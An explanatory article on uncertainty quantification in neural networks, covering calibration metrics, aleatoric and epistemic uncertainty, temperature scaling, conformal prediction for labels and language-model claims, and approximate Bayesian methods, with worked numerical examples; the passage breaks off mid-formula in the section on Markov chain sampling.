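# Uncertainty quantification in neural networks, and whether understanding their mechanisms improves it

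## What does it mean for a neural network to be uncertain?

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how much people can rely on a neural network's answer. A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or a sentence. Its wrong answers often look just like its right ones. A hospital that uses a network to read scans would therefore like a number beside each reading to help staff decide which readings to send to a specialist. Most networks produce such numbers, but they may not mean what they appear to mean, and researchers have spent decades on ways to repair or replace them. Some researchers now argue that understanding how a network computes its answers will lead to better numbers.

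### From input to probability

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds further constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, the activation function. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the whole computation in three lines:

l₀ = x
lᵢ = sᵢ(Wᵢ lᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)
y = lₙ

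Here x is the input, y is the output, and Wᵢ, bᵢ and sᵢ are the weights, biases and activation function of layer i. For example, a single unit with weights 0.5 and −1, a bias of 0.2, and inputs 2 and 0.4 computes 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit passes 0.8 to the next layer. The numbers a network computes while processing an input, such as this 0.8, are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training, which gradually adjusts them to fit the examples. Training normally produces one setting of the weights, though many others might have fitted the same examples about as well. Bayesian methods keep track of these alternatives with a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior.

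In a network that chooses among options, the last layer gives each option a raw score, its logit. The softmax formula turns logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits keeps their order but raises the top probability to about 0.87. Softmax guarantees positive numbers that add up to one, but not that options with a probability of 0.87 turn out right 87% of the time.

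A language model is a network of this sort whose options are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68.

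Liu and colleagues also distinguish confidence from uncertainty, terms that many papers use interchangeably. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns, in any form, to a particular answer being right. Uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over all the answers it might give to a question. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. A model can be very uncertain over a large set of answers and still have high confidence in one of them.

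### Three questions that one number cannot settle

Suppose a network classifies photographs of moles as harmless or malignant. A patient wants to know how likely the network's answer about their mole is to be right. The developers, deciding whether to pay for more photographs, want to know how much that answer would change with more data. A regulator wants to know how often the network will fail across all the photographs clinics will give it.

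The patient and the developers are asking about the model's uncertainty about the world, including what this mole is and how much the training photographs revealed about moles like it. The regulator is asking about people's uncertainty about the model. Nobody knows what the network will do with millions of untested photographs, even though its weights are fixed and, with ordinary settings, the same photograph produces the same probabilities every time. If failures are rare, a test may not find any.

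These questions are easy to mix up, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) attributes much of the confusion in the field to doing so. A model's uncertainty can be calculated from the model alone, but measuring its performance requires comparing its predictions with an outside standard. A model with mistaken beliefs may report very little uncertainty. The paper concludes that nobody should trust a model based on its own uncertainty without checking it against external evidence.

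### Chance and ignorance

Textbooks divide a model's uncertainty about the world into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain, given the inputs available, no matter how much training data the model had. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a language model predicting the toss of a fair coin, where more training text can't raise its accuracy above 50%.

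The standard way of putting numbers on the two kinds starts from several plausible models instead of one. These might be samples from the posterior or members of an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately whose predictions a program averages. Write p for the prediction of one model, E for the average over models and y for the outcome. Then

H[E p] = E H[p] + I(y; weights)

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which represents total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, or how much learning the right weights would reduce uncertainty about the outcome on average. It is large when the models disagree, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty.

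If two equally likely models give "malignant" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models instead give 0.5, the average and the total stay the same, but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric because the predictions are identical. Someone who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these cases apart, even though labeling more photographs looks worthwhile only in the first.

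Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) point out in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that the equation follows directly from the chain rule of entropy, so the mathematics is beyond dispute. People disagree about whether its two terms deserve their names.

### Where the division gives way

*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the coin's exact position, speed and spin could predict the toss better than chance. Uncertainty that had been attributed to chance would then count as ignorance. The same happens in practice when somebody measures an additional feature of each case, which *JUCAL* (2026) describes as a way to reduce "irreducible" uncertainty by reformulating the problem. The distinction can still be useful, but "aleatoric" always means "aleatoric given these inputs".

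The definitions also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed its candidates to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Under the entropy equation, its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of one bit, because the candidates disagree completely. Under a rival definition, which counts how many models are still plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. The paper describes a similar disagreement over aleatoric uncertainty. If a straight line is fitted to data that follow a curve, some error remains however much data is collected. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while others object that a better choice of model would remove it.

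*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts its usual definition, as uncertainty that more data would reduce. In Young's example, inputs are of two sorts, 0 and 1. All the training data are of sort 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At sort 1 the label equals a hidden bit, which has no effect on sort 0. The model has one bit of uncertainty about the label at 1, and the usual measure classes all of it as epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would have none. But more examples of sort 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, however many there were, while a single example of sort 1 would remove it. Young therefore proposes that we call uncertainty reducible only if we name the kind of data that would reduce it. Bickford Smith and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from decision theory. In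 their account, reducible uncertainty has a definite size only after someone has specified a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data.

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in experiments. Kirchhof and colleagues cite work by Mucsányi and others in which estimates of the two, from a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The two estimates therefore carried almost the same information.

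Language models make matters worse, because much of their uncertainty comes from the question and not from noise or missing knowledge. The uncertainty in a vague question is irreducible in the sense that more training data won't remove it, but the model can remove it by asking what the user meant. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) measured how much this matters, using 539 sets of three matched questions: one version with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers (name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War), and one missing so much context that nobody could answer it without clarification. It tested 16 methods of estimating uncertainty on five models and scored how well each method ranked good responses above bad ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. All 16 methods scored lower when questions had several acceptable answers,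 and also when they lacked context. Multiple answers most affected the confidence that models stated in words, whose score fell from 0.61 to 0.26. Estimated uncertainty rose when there were several acceptable answers, even if the model knew one of them, and fell when context was missing.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) reports that uncertainty estimates become little better than guessing when questions have several valid answers. The tests measured how well estimates rank questions by the model's true epistemic error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups, scored 0.73–0.91 on questions with one answer but 0.52–0.59 on a set of 468 questions with several valid answers. Mutual information across three different models fell from 0.85–0.87 to 0.50–0.51. There is a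 proof that the prediction alone does not determine this error. A 50–50 prediction is exactly right if the truth is 50–50, but a full bit away from it if one answer is certain.

The two sets of results differ in severity partly because they measure different things. Goloburda and colleagues accept any valid answer as right. Tomov and colleagues require the model to match a distribution, which they estimate by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each answer together with the subject of the question. That standard makes sense for treatments that doctors use at different rates, but it is odd for a question that asks for one of the three components of fire, since any of them would satisfy the user. The milder figures are the better guide when the question is only whether an answer is right.

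Sale and others, whom Alamri and colleagues quote, defend the division and blame the failures on particular mathematical frameworks. Separating sources of uncertainty also seems to help. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), information about whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure in the study, though the method needs training questions labelled for ambiguity. Even Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms for choosing training data. On this evidence, the terms work as names for the two halves of the entropy equation but are a poor guide to what would make a language model less uncertain.

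### Checking confidence against results

People need outcomes to judge whether a model's confidence is any good. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so 80% of answers given with 80% confidence should be right. A single answer can't show this because it is either right or wrong. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by simulating peer review, credit risk and a security audit, so they knew the true probability behind every case. With real data, evaluators have to group answers of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two across bins, weighted by bin size.

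Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

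Suppose two forecasters each assign a confidence to the same 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right. Forecaster A assigns 70% to every answer. Forecaster B assigns 90% to 750 answers, of which 675 are right, and 10% to the other 250, of which 25 are right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B is useful. A hospital with B's numbers could send 250 cases to a specialist and catch 225 of the 300 errors. With A's numbers it could only choose 250 cases at random, which would contain about 75 errors. A random right answer is in B's 90% group with probability 675/700, and a random wrong one is in its 10% group with probability 225/300, so both happen with probability 0.72. B's AUROC is this 0.72 plus half the 0.27 probability of a tie. A's shortfall can be measured with log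 loss, a relative of the Brier score that takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Dai and colleagues show that when a model always reports the overall rate, as A does, its shortfall under log loss equals all the information that the inputs carry about the outcomes.

ECE can also make a forecaster look better calibrated than it is, because errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives 72% confidence to answers that are right 68% of the time, and 68% confidence to equally many answers that are right 72% of the time. If both groups fall in the same bin, the ECE is zero, even though the forecaster is more confident in the answers that are less often right.

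All these scores describe performance on the inputs used to measure them. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained and tested on and those it meets in use. Young's construction is an extreme case, with no training data from one sort of input. The effect of a shift depends on what changes. If hard questions become more common, so that B's two groups hold 500 answers each, but accuracy within each group stays the same, B is still perfectly calibrated. A still assigns 70% confidence but is now right only half the time, so its ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. If instead the groups keep their old sizes but the new questions are misleading, and only 450 of B's 750 confident answers are right, B's reported confidences stay the same, but its ECE is now 0.225, its Brier score 0.27 and its AUROC 0.69.

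## Can a network's output probabilities be trusted or repaired?

A classifier's probabilities are often too high, partly because of how it is trained. Training usually lowers cross-entropy, or log loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right label. Suppose there are two labels, and the right one's logit is higher by 2. Its probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Doubling both logits raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02, and doubling them again gives 0.9997 and 0.0003. Once the right label has the highest logit for every training example, scaling up the logits lowers the loss on all of them, so training keeps making the logits larger.

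On new photographs, some of the top labels are wrong. If the wrong label leads by 2, doubling that lead twice raises the loss from 2.1 to 4.0 and then 8.0. But training doesn't use these photographs, so nothing offsets the push toward larger leads. The problem comes from fitting a flexible network to a limited set of examples until it gets them all right. Cross-entropy itself is not at fault, since with unlimited data only the true probabilities would minimise it.

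*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because its probabilities became less reliable. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.165 on this task, compared with 0.049 for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. Across 19 combinations of network and dataset, including datasets of news articles and film reviews, ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10.

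Guo and colleagues also found that calibration got worse when they added layers, widened layers, used batch normalisation (which standardises activations during training) or reduced weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these changes caused the problem, but many readers concluded that bigger and more accurate networks would be more overconfident.

That trend did not last. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which use the same basic architecture as most language models. Larger members of a family usually had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary test photographs, but a lower one under distribution shift. The amount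 of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. One network had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, a simple repair described below, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered more.

By 2025, some networks were underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, a newer network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8%, with an ECE of 0.038. On medical images, convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, were better calibrated than transformers of any generation. The study compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, so it can't show which difference explains the results. The safest conclusion is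 that a network's age or accuracy can't be used to predict whether it will be overconfident or underconfident, so this has to be measured on the kind of data the network will be used on.

### Confidence far from the training data

Overconfidence on some inputs is unavoidable in a large class of networks, those whose activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings such a network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

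The argument starts from the fact that a ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as the same units stay on, every logit is a straight-line function of the input, z = Vx + a. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. Now take an input x and move outward through 2x, 3x and so on. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the path eventually enters a last region and stays there. From then on the logits at αx are αVx + a, and the gap between options k and j is

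α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vₖ and vⱼ are rows of V. Unless two options grow at exactly the same rate, the leading option's gap over every other grows without limit, and softmax turns it into near-certainty. If the gap is 0.2α, for example, confidence is 0.55 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the network has ever had training examples out there.

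Hein and colleagues tested the result by scaling up images of random noise until networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 8.1 for one that sorts photographs into ten categories of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images because their pixel values fall outside the allowed range, and the theorem does not directly apply within that range. But the networks were also too confident on real images unrelated to their task. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence averaged 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test photographs.

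Training on noise images altered to provoke high confidence reduced the 0.80 to 0.26 without hurting accuracy. The network still reached 99.9% confidence on noise images when they were scaled up enough, and the median factor needed was 45. The proof does not apply directly to transformers, because they normalise their activations and so are not piecewise linear.

### Rescaling the probabilities

Recalibration leaves the network's weights alone and corrects the probabilities afterwards. It needs held-out data, meaning examples with known answers that training did not use. The most popular method is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number T before applying softmax:

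qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

To fit T, a developer runs the network once on the held-out examples, stores the logits, and searches for the T that minimizes average cross-entropy. This takes a fraction of a second. An overconfident network gets a T above 1 and an underconfident one a T below 1. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, whereas plain softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

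Temperature scaling cannot change the order of the options. Because T is positive, zᵢ/T is larger than zⱼ/T whenever zᵢ is larger than zⱼ. Exponentials preserve that order, and all the options share a denominator, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling can bring a network's confidence closer to its accuracy on average. But when there are only two options, it also preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence, so AUROC doesn't change and the network gets no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Temperature scaling also doesn't remove the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, since a T of 2 roughly doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

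Platt scaling is an older method for tasks with two options. It fits two numbers, a and b, and reports q = σ(az + b), where z is the logit for "yes" and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the two-option version of softmax. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0. The offset b helps when a network leans towards one answer, but it can change answers. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the probability for a logit of 2 falls from 0.88 to 0.62, while the probability for a logit of 0.5 falls from 0.62 to 0.44, which turns a "yes" into a "no".

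Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the outcomes in squared error. Suppose four held-out answers have confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are wrong, right, wrong and right. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method averages their outcomes, giving corrected values of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Four answers are too few for such a flexible method, which can easily fit noise.

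Guo and colleagues compared these methods with matrix scaling, which makes each new logit a weighted mix of all the old ones. Some of their ECE results were:

| Task and network | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LeNet | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet, 152-layer network | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.048 | did not converge |
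| Film reviews in five grades, TreeLSTM | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.024 |

Matrix scaling made calibration worse on CIFAR-100, where it had 10,100 parameters and only 5,000 held-out photographs to fit them. Temperature scaling has one parameter, which was enough for the 110-layer network because most of its error came from logits that were all too large. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident networks, and cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 in tests by Hekler and colleagues. Isotonic regression did even better on ImageNet, but temperature scaling was more reliable on the medical images.

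Recalibrating a network on held-out data assumes that those data resemble the data it will see later. Minderer and colleagues cite a comparison by Ovadia and others in which better calibration on familiar data did not necessarily carry over to shifted data. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could even make calibration worse. They corrupted ImageNet photographs with effects such as blur, fog and noise at five levels of severity. For a recent network called EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 at level four and by 0.034 at level five.

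A made-up example shows how temperature scaling can worsen calibration under a shift. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. Under the shift, its accuracy falls to 78% and its confidence to 74%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. Temperature scaling on the original data would have raised its average confidence to 86%. If the shift then lowered that to 84%, the network would be overconfident by 6 points. Without scaling, its initial underconfidence keeps it from becoming overconfident when accuracy falls more than confidence.

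Language models add further difficulties. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on one dataset does not generalise to others, so each dataset needs its own. This is a problem for a chatbot, whose users may ask about anything. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that temperature can only flatten or sharpen a model's existing probability distribution and cannot move probability to outputs that the model ranks low. The standard methods also assume that every held-out case has one right label, as *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) observes. If three doctors in ten would call a mole malignant, recalibrating against the majority's label makes the network report more certainty than the doctors have.

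### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes another approach. It returns a set of possible answers and limits how often the set will miss the right one. This is closer to the regulator's question about how often a network will fail than to the patient's question about one mole. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target of 90%:

1. Set aside 99 photographs with known labels that played no part in training.
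2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right label. High scores mean bad mistakes.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new photograph, compute the score that each label would have if it were right, and return every label at or below the threshold.

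If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 produce a set of two labels, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 produce a set of one.

The guarantee requires the 99 photographs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Independent random draws from one source satisfy this. Ignoring ties, the right label's score on the new photograph is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of ranking among the first 90, and whenever it does, the right label is in the set. This argument assumes nothing about the network. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that if the network's scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the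 right label often enough, but they would be large and useless.

The 90% is an average over new inputs and possible calibration sets. Long-run coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) varies from one calibration set to another. With 99 calibration photographs, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 photographs, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

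The guarantee also doesn't apply to any particular input. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never do for the other 10%. Average coverage meets the 90% target, even though every set for the second group is wrong. Developers can calibrate separately for groups they can identify, if they have enough cases from each, but no method can guarantee useful coverage for every input without further assumptions. A doctor who gets a set containing only "harmless" therefore can't conclude that this label has a 90% chance of being right.

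### When the data change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and the resulting loss of coverage is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks through the COVID-19 pandemic. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. Target coverage was 90% in every task. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in the least affected task and by 77 in the most affected.

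Standard tests detected shift in all eight tasks, but the size of their readings was almost unrelated to how much coverage dropped. How heavily a model relied on its most important input feature predicted the drop better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. However, these models were collections of decision trees, and the correlation was only 0.43 for a small neural network.

If people know how the inputs have changed, they can correct for it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease classifier calibrated on scans that are half from infants and half from adults, in a hospital where 5% of patients are infants. Each calibration score gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old one, which is 0.1 for infants and 1.9 for adults, and the threshold comes from the weighted scores. This restores the guarantee as long as the relation between scans and diseases has stayed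 the same. For gradual drift, they describe a method that gives older cases less weight. Its coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 Σ w̃ᵢεᵢ

where w̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of case i and εᵢ measures, from 0 to 1, how far that case's distribution is from the new one. Nobody knows the εᵢ in advance, so the formula shows what matters without saying how much coverage a user will actually get.

Other methods do not require known weights. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the network to label new, unlabelled images and recalibrate on those labels, adding some randomness where its predictions are uncertain. Their bounds hold only if the size of the shift is limited. In experiments on three image datasets, the method recovered part of the lost coverage but produced larger sets. *Optimal training-conditional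 regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) lists further approaches, including methods for shifts that change only label frequencies and methods that prepare for the worst shift within some range. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, which users have to justify for their own data.

### Removing doubtful claims from written answers

A set of possible labels is practical for a photograph but not for a language model's answer, which could be any of countless paragraphs. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead make an answer less specific until it is probably right. Their program splits the answer into separate claims and scores each one, for example by counting how often it reappears in five new answers to the same question. It then deletes the claims that score below a threshold and combines the rest.

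The program sets the threshold using answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer has four claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and only the claim that scores 3 is false. The filter has to remove every claim that scores 3 or less, including the true claim that scores 1. With 99 checked answers and a 90% target, the program uses the 90th smallest of these thresholds. A filtered answer to a new question then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims, provided the questions are exchangeable.

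Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 answers from GPT-4 by hand in each of three areas. For short biographies, deleting about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from between 25% and 30% to about 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points, and for mathematics, deleting about a tenth produced a similar gain. One filtered biography of a Romanian activist kept little more than his dates, his occupation and the region he came from.

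An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee, because it contains nothing false. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when models answered using reference documents, high targets often caused the filter to leave answers that were empty or told the user nothing. The guarantee failed when the questions differed from the calibration data or when distracting material was present. Small models that check whether a document supports a claim matched or outperformed language models asked to rate their own confidence in the claim, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

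Several groups are trying to improve the method. A single threshold may work for some topics and fail for others, so *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the prompt, which improved reliability within subgroups. Deleting claims one at a time can also break a chain of reasoning, for example by removing "x = 3" and keeping "so x² = 9". *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) maps which claims depend on which and requires the remaining claims to form a coherent argument, although this map may not be available in practice. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples complete answers that score well as a whole instead of deleting claims. This stayed close to the target for factual accuracy and produced more useful answers than filtering did, especially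 when the claims depended heavily on one another.

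## How do Bayesian methods turn doubt about the weights into doubt about the answer?

Bayesian methods average the predictions of all the plausible settings of the weights, whereas recalibration and conformal prediction both start from one trained network. When those predictions differ, the averaged answer is less confident.

The calculation needs a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over the weights w that a developer chooses before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior:

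p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training labels. Dividing by p(D), the average likelihood under the prior, makes the posterior add up to one. The probability of an outcome y for a new input x is then an average over the posterior, called the predictive integral:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose a network's weights have only three possible settings, all equally probable under the prior, and the first makes the training labels twice as likely as each of the others does. The posterior probabilities of the settings are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. For an ordinary mole, the three resulting networks give "malignant" probabilities of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.88, and their average, weighted by the posterior probabilities, is 0.90. For an unusual mole, they give 0.95, 0.50 and 0.10, and the weighted average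 is about 0.63, compared with 0.95 from the best-fitting network alone.

Real networks have too many possible weight settings to list. Even 100 weights with only ten possible values each would have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, and many networks have millions of weights. The predictive integral and the integral for p(D) also have no exact formula, because the output depends on the weights through several nonlinear layers. Ordinary training avoids both integrals by searching for the single setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) setting. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, this amounts to training with weight decay, because the logarithm of the prior is then a penalty on squared weights.

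### Ways to approximate the posterior

Practical methods replace the posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute with. The table compares the computing resources they need for a network with N weights and a prediction that averages over S sampled settings of those weights.

| Method | Numbers to store | Network runs per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational inference with a factorised Gaussian | 2N | S |
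| Monte Carlo dropout | N | S |
| Laplace approximation of the last layer | N, plus a covariance matrix for that layer | 1 |
| SWAG | 2N, plus some recent settings of the weights | S |
| Markov chain sampling | S × N | S |

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual choice is a factorised Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean μ and standard deviation σ and treats the weights as independent. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

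E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weight settings that fit the labels, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. At each training step, a program draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for each weight, sets w = μ + σε, runs the network on some examples, and adjusts μ and σ to raise the bound. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Graves and, later, Blundell and others with making this practical. To make a prediction, the program draws several weight settings from q and averages the network's outputs.

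Treating weights as independent makes q too narrow. Suppose the data fix the sum of two weights almost exactly but barely constrain their difference, so that each has a posterior standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The closest factorised Gaussian gives each weight a standard deviation of only √(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14, because a wider one would often produce pairs with the wrong sum. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports that variational networks become less certain where training data are sparse, but that large evaluations often found them overconfident on inputs unlike the training data. It attributes this overconfidence to the narrow approximation, not to Bayesian inference itself.

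The problem gets worse as networks grow. *Scalable Bayesian neural networks by layer-wise input augmentation* (Trinh, Kaski and Heinonen, 2020) tested a small network that classifies pictures of clothing at increasing sizes. With a factorised Gaussian over the weights, the network's error rose markedly once it had more than about 165,000 parameters. The paper's alternative gives each weight a single value and puts the distribution on random factors that multiply each layer's inputs. In one common 16-layer network, this reduces the number of uncertain quantities from 138 million to about 37,000.

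Monte Carlo dropout is much simpler. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of activations to zero at each step, and developers normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network several times on the same input, and averaging the results. But the dropout rate largely determines how much the outputs vary. Suppose a logit is the sum of four contributions of 1, and dropout removes each with probability 0.5 and doubles the survivors. The logit then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a million, whereas a true posterior would normally narrow with more data.

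SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) estimates uncertainty about the weights from the values they take during training. After ordinary training, a developer continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, records them at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to the recorded values. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, note that this requires little more computation than standard training. But larger steps make the weights move further, so the Gaussian's width partly depends on the learning rate. The method also covers only the region around one solution.

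Markov chain sampling doesn't assume a Gaussian. Write U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w), which is low where the posterior is high. A simple version, Langevin sampling, repeats the step

w_new = w − h∇U(w) + √(2h) ε

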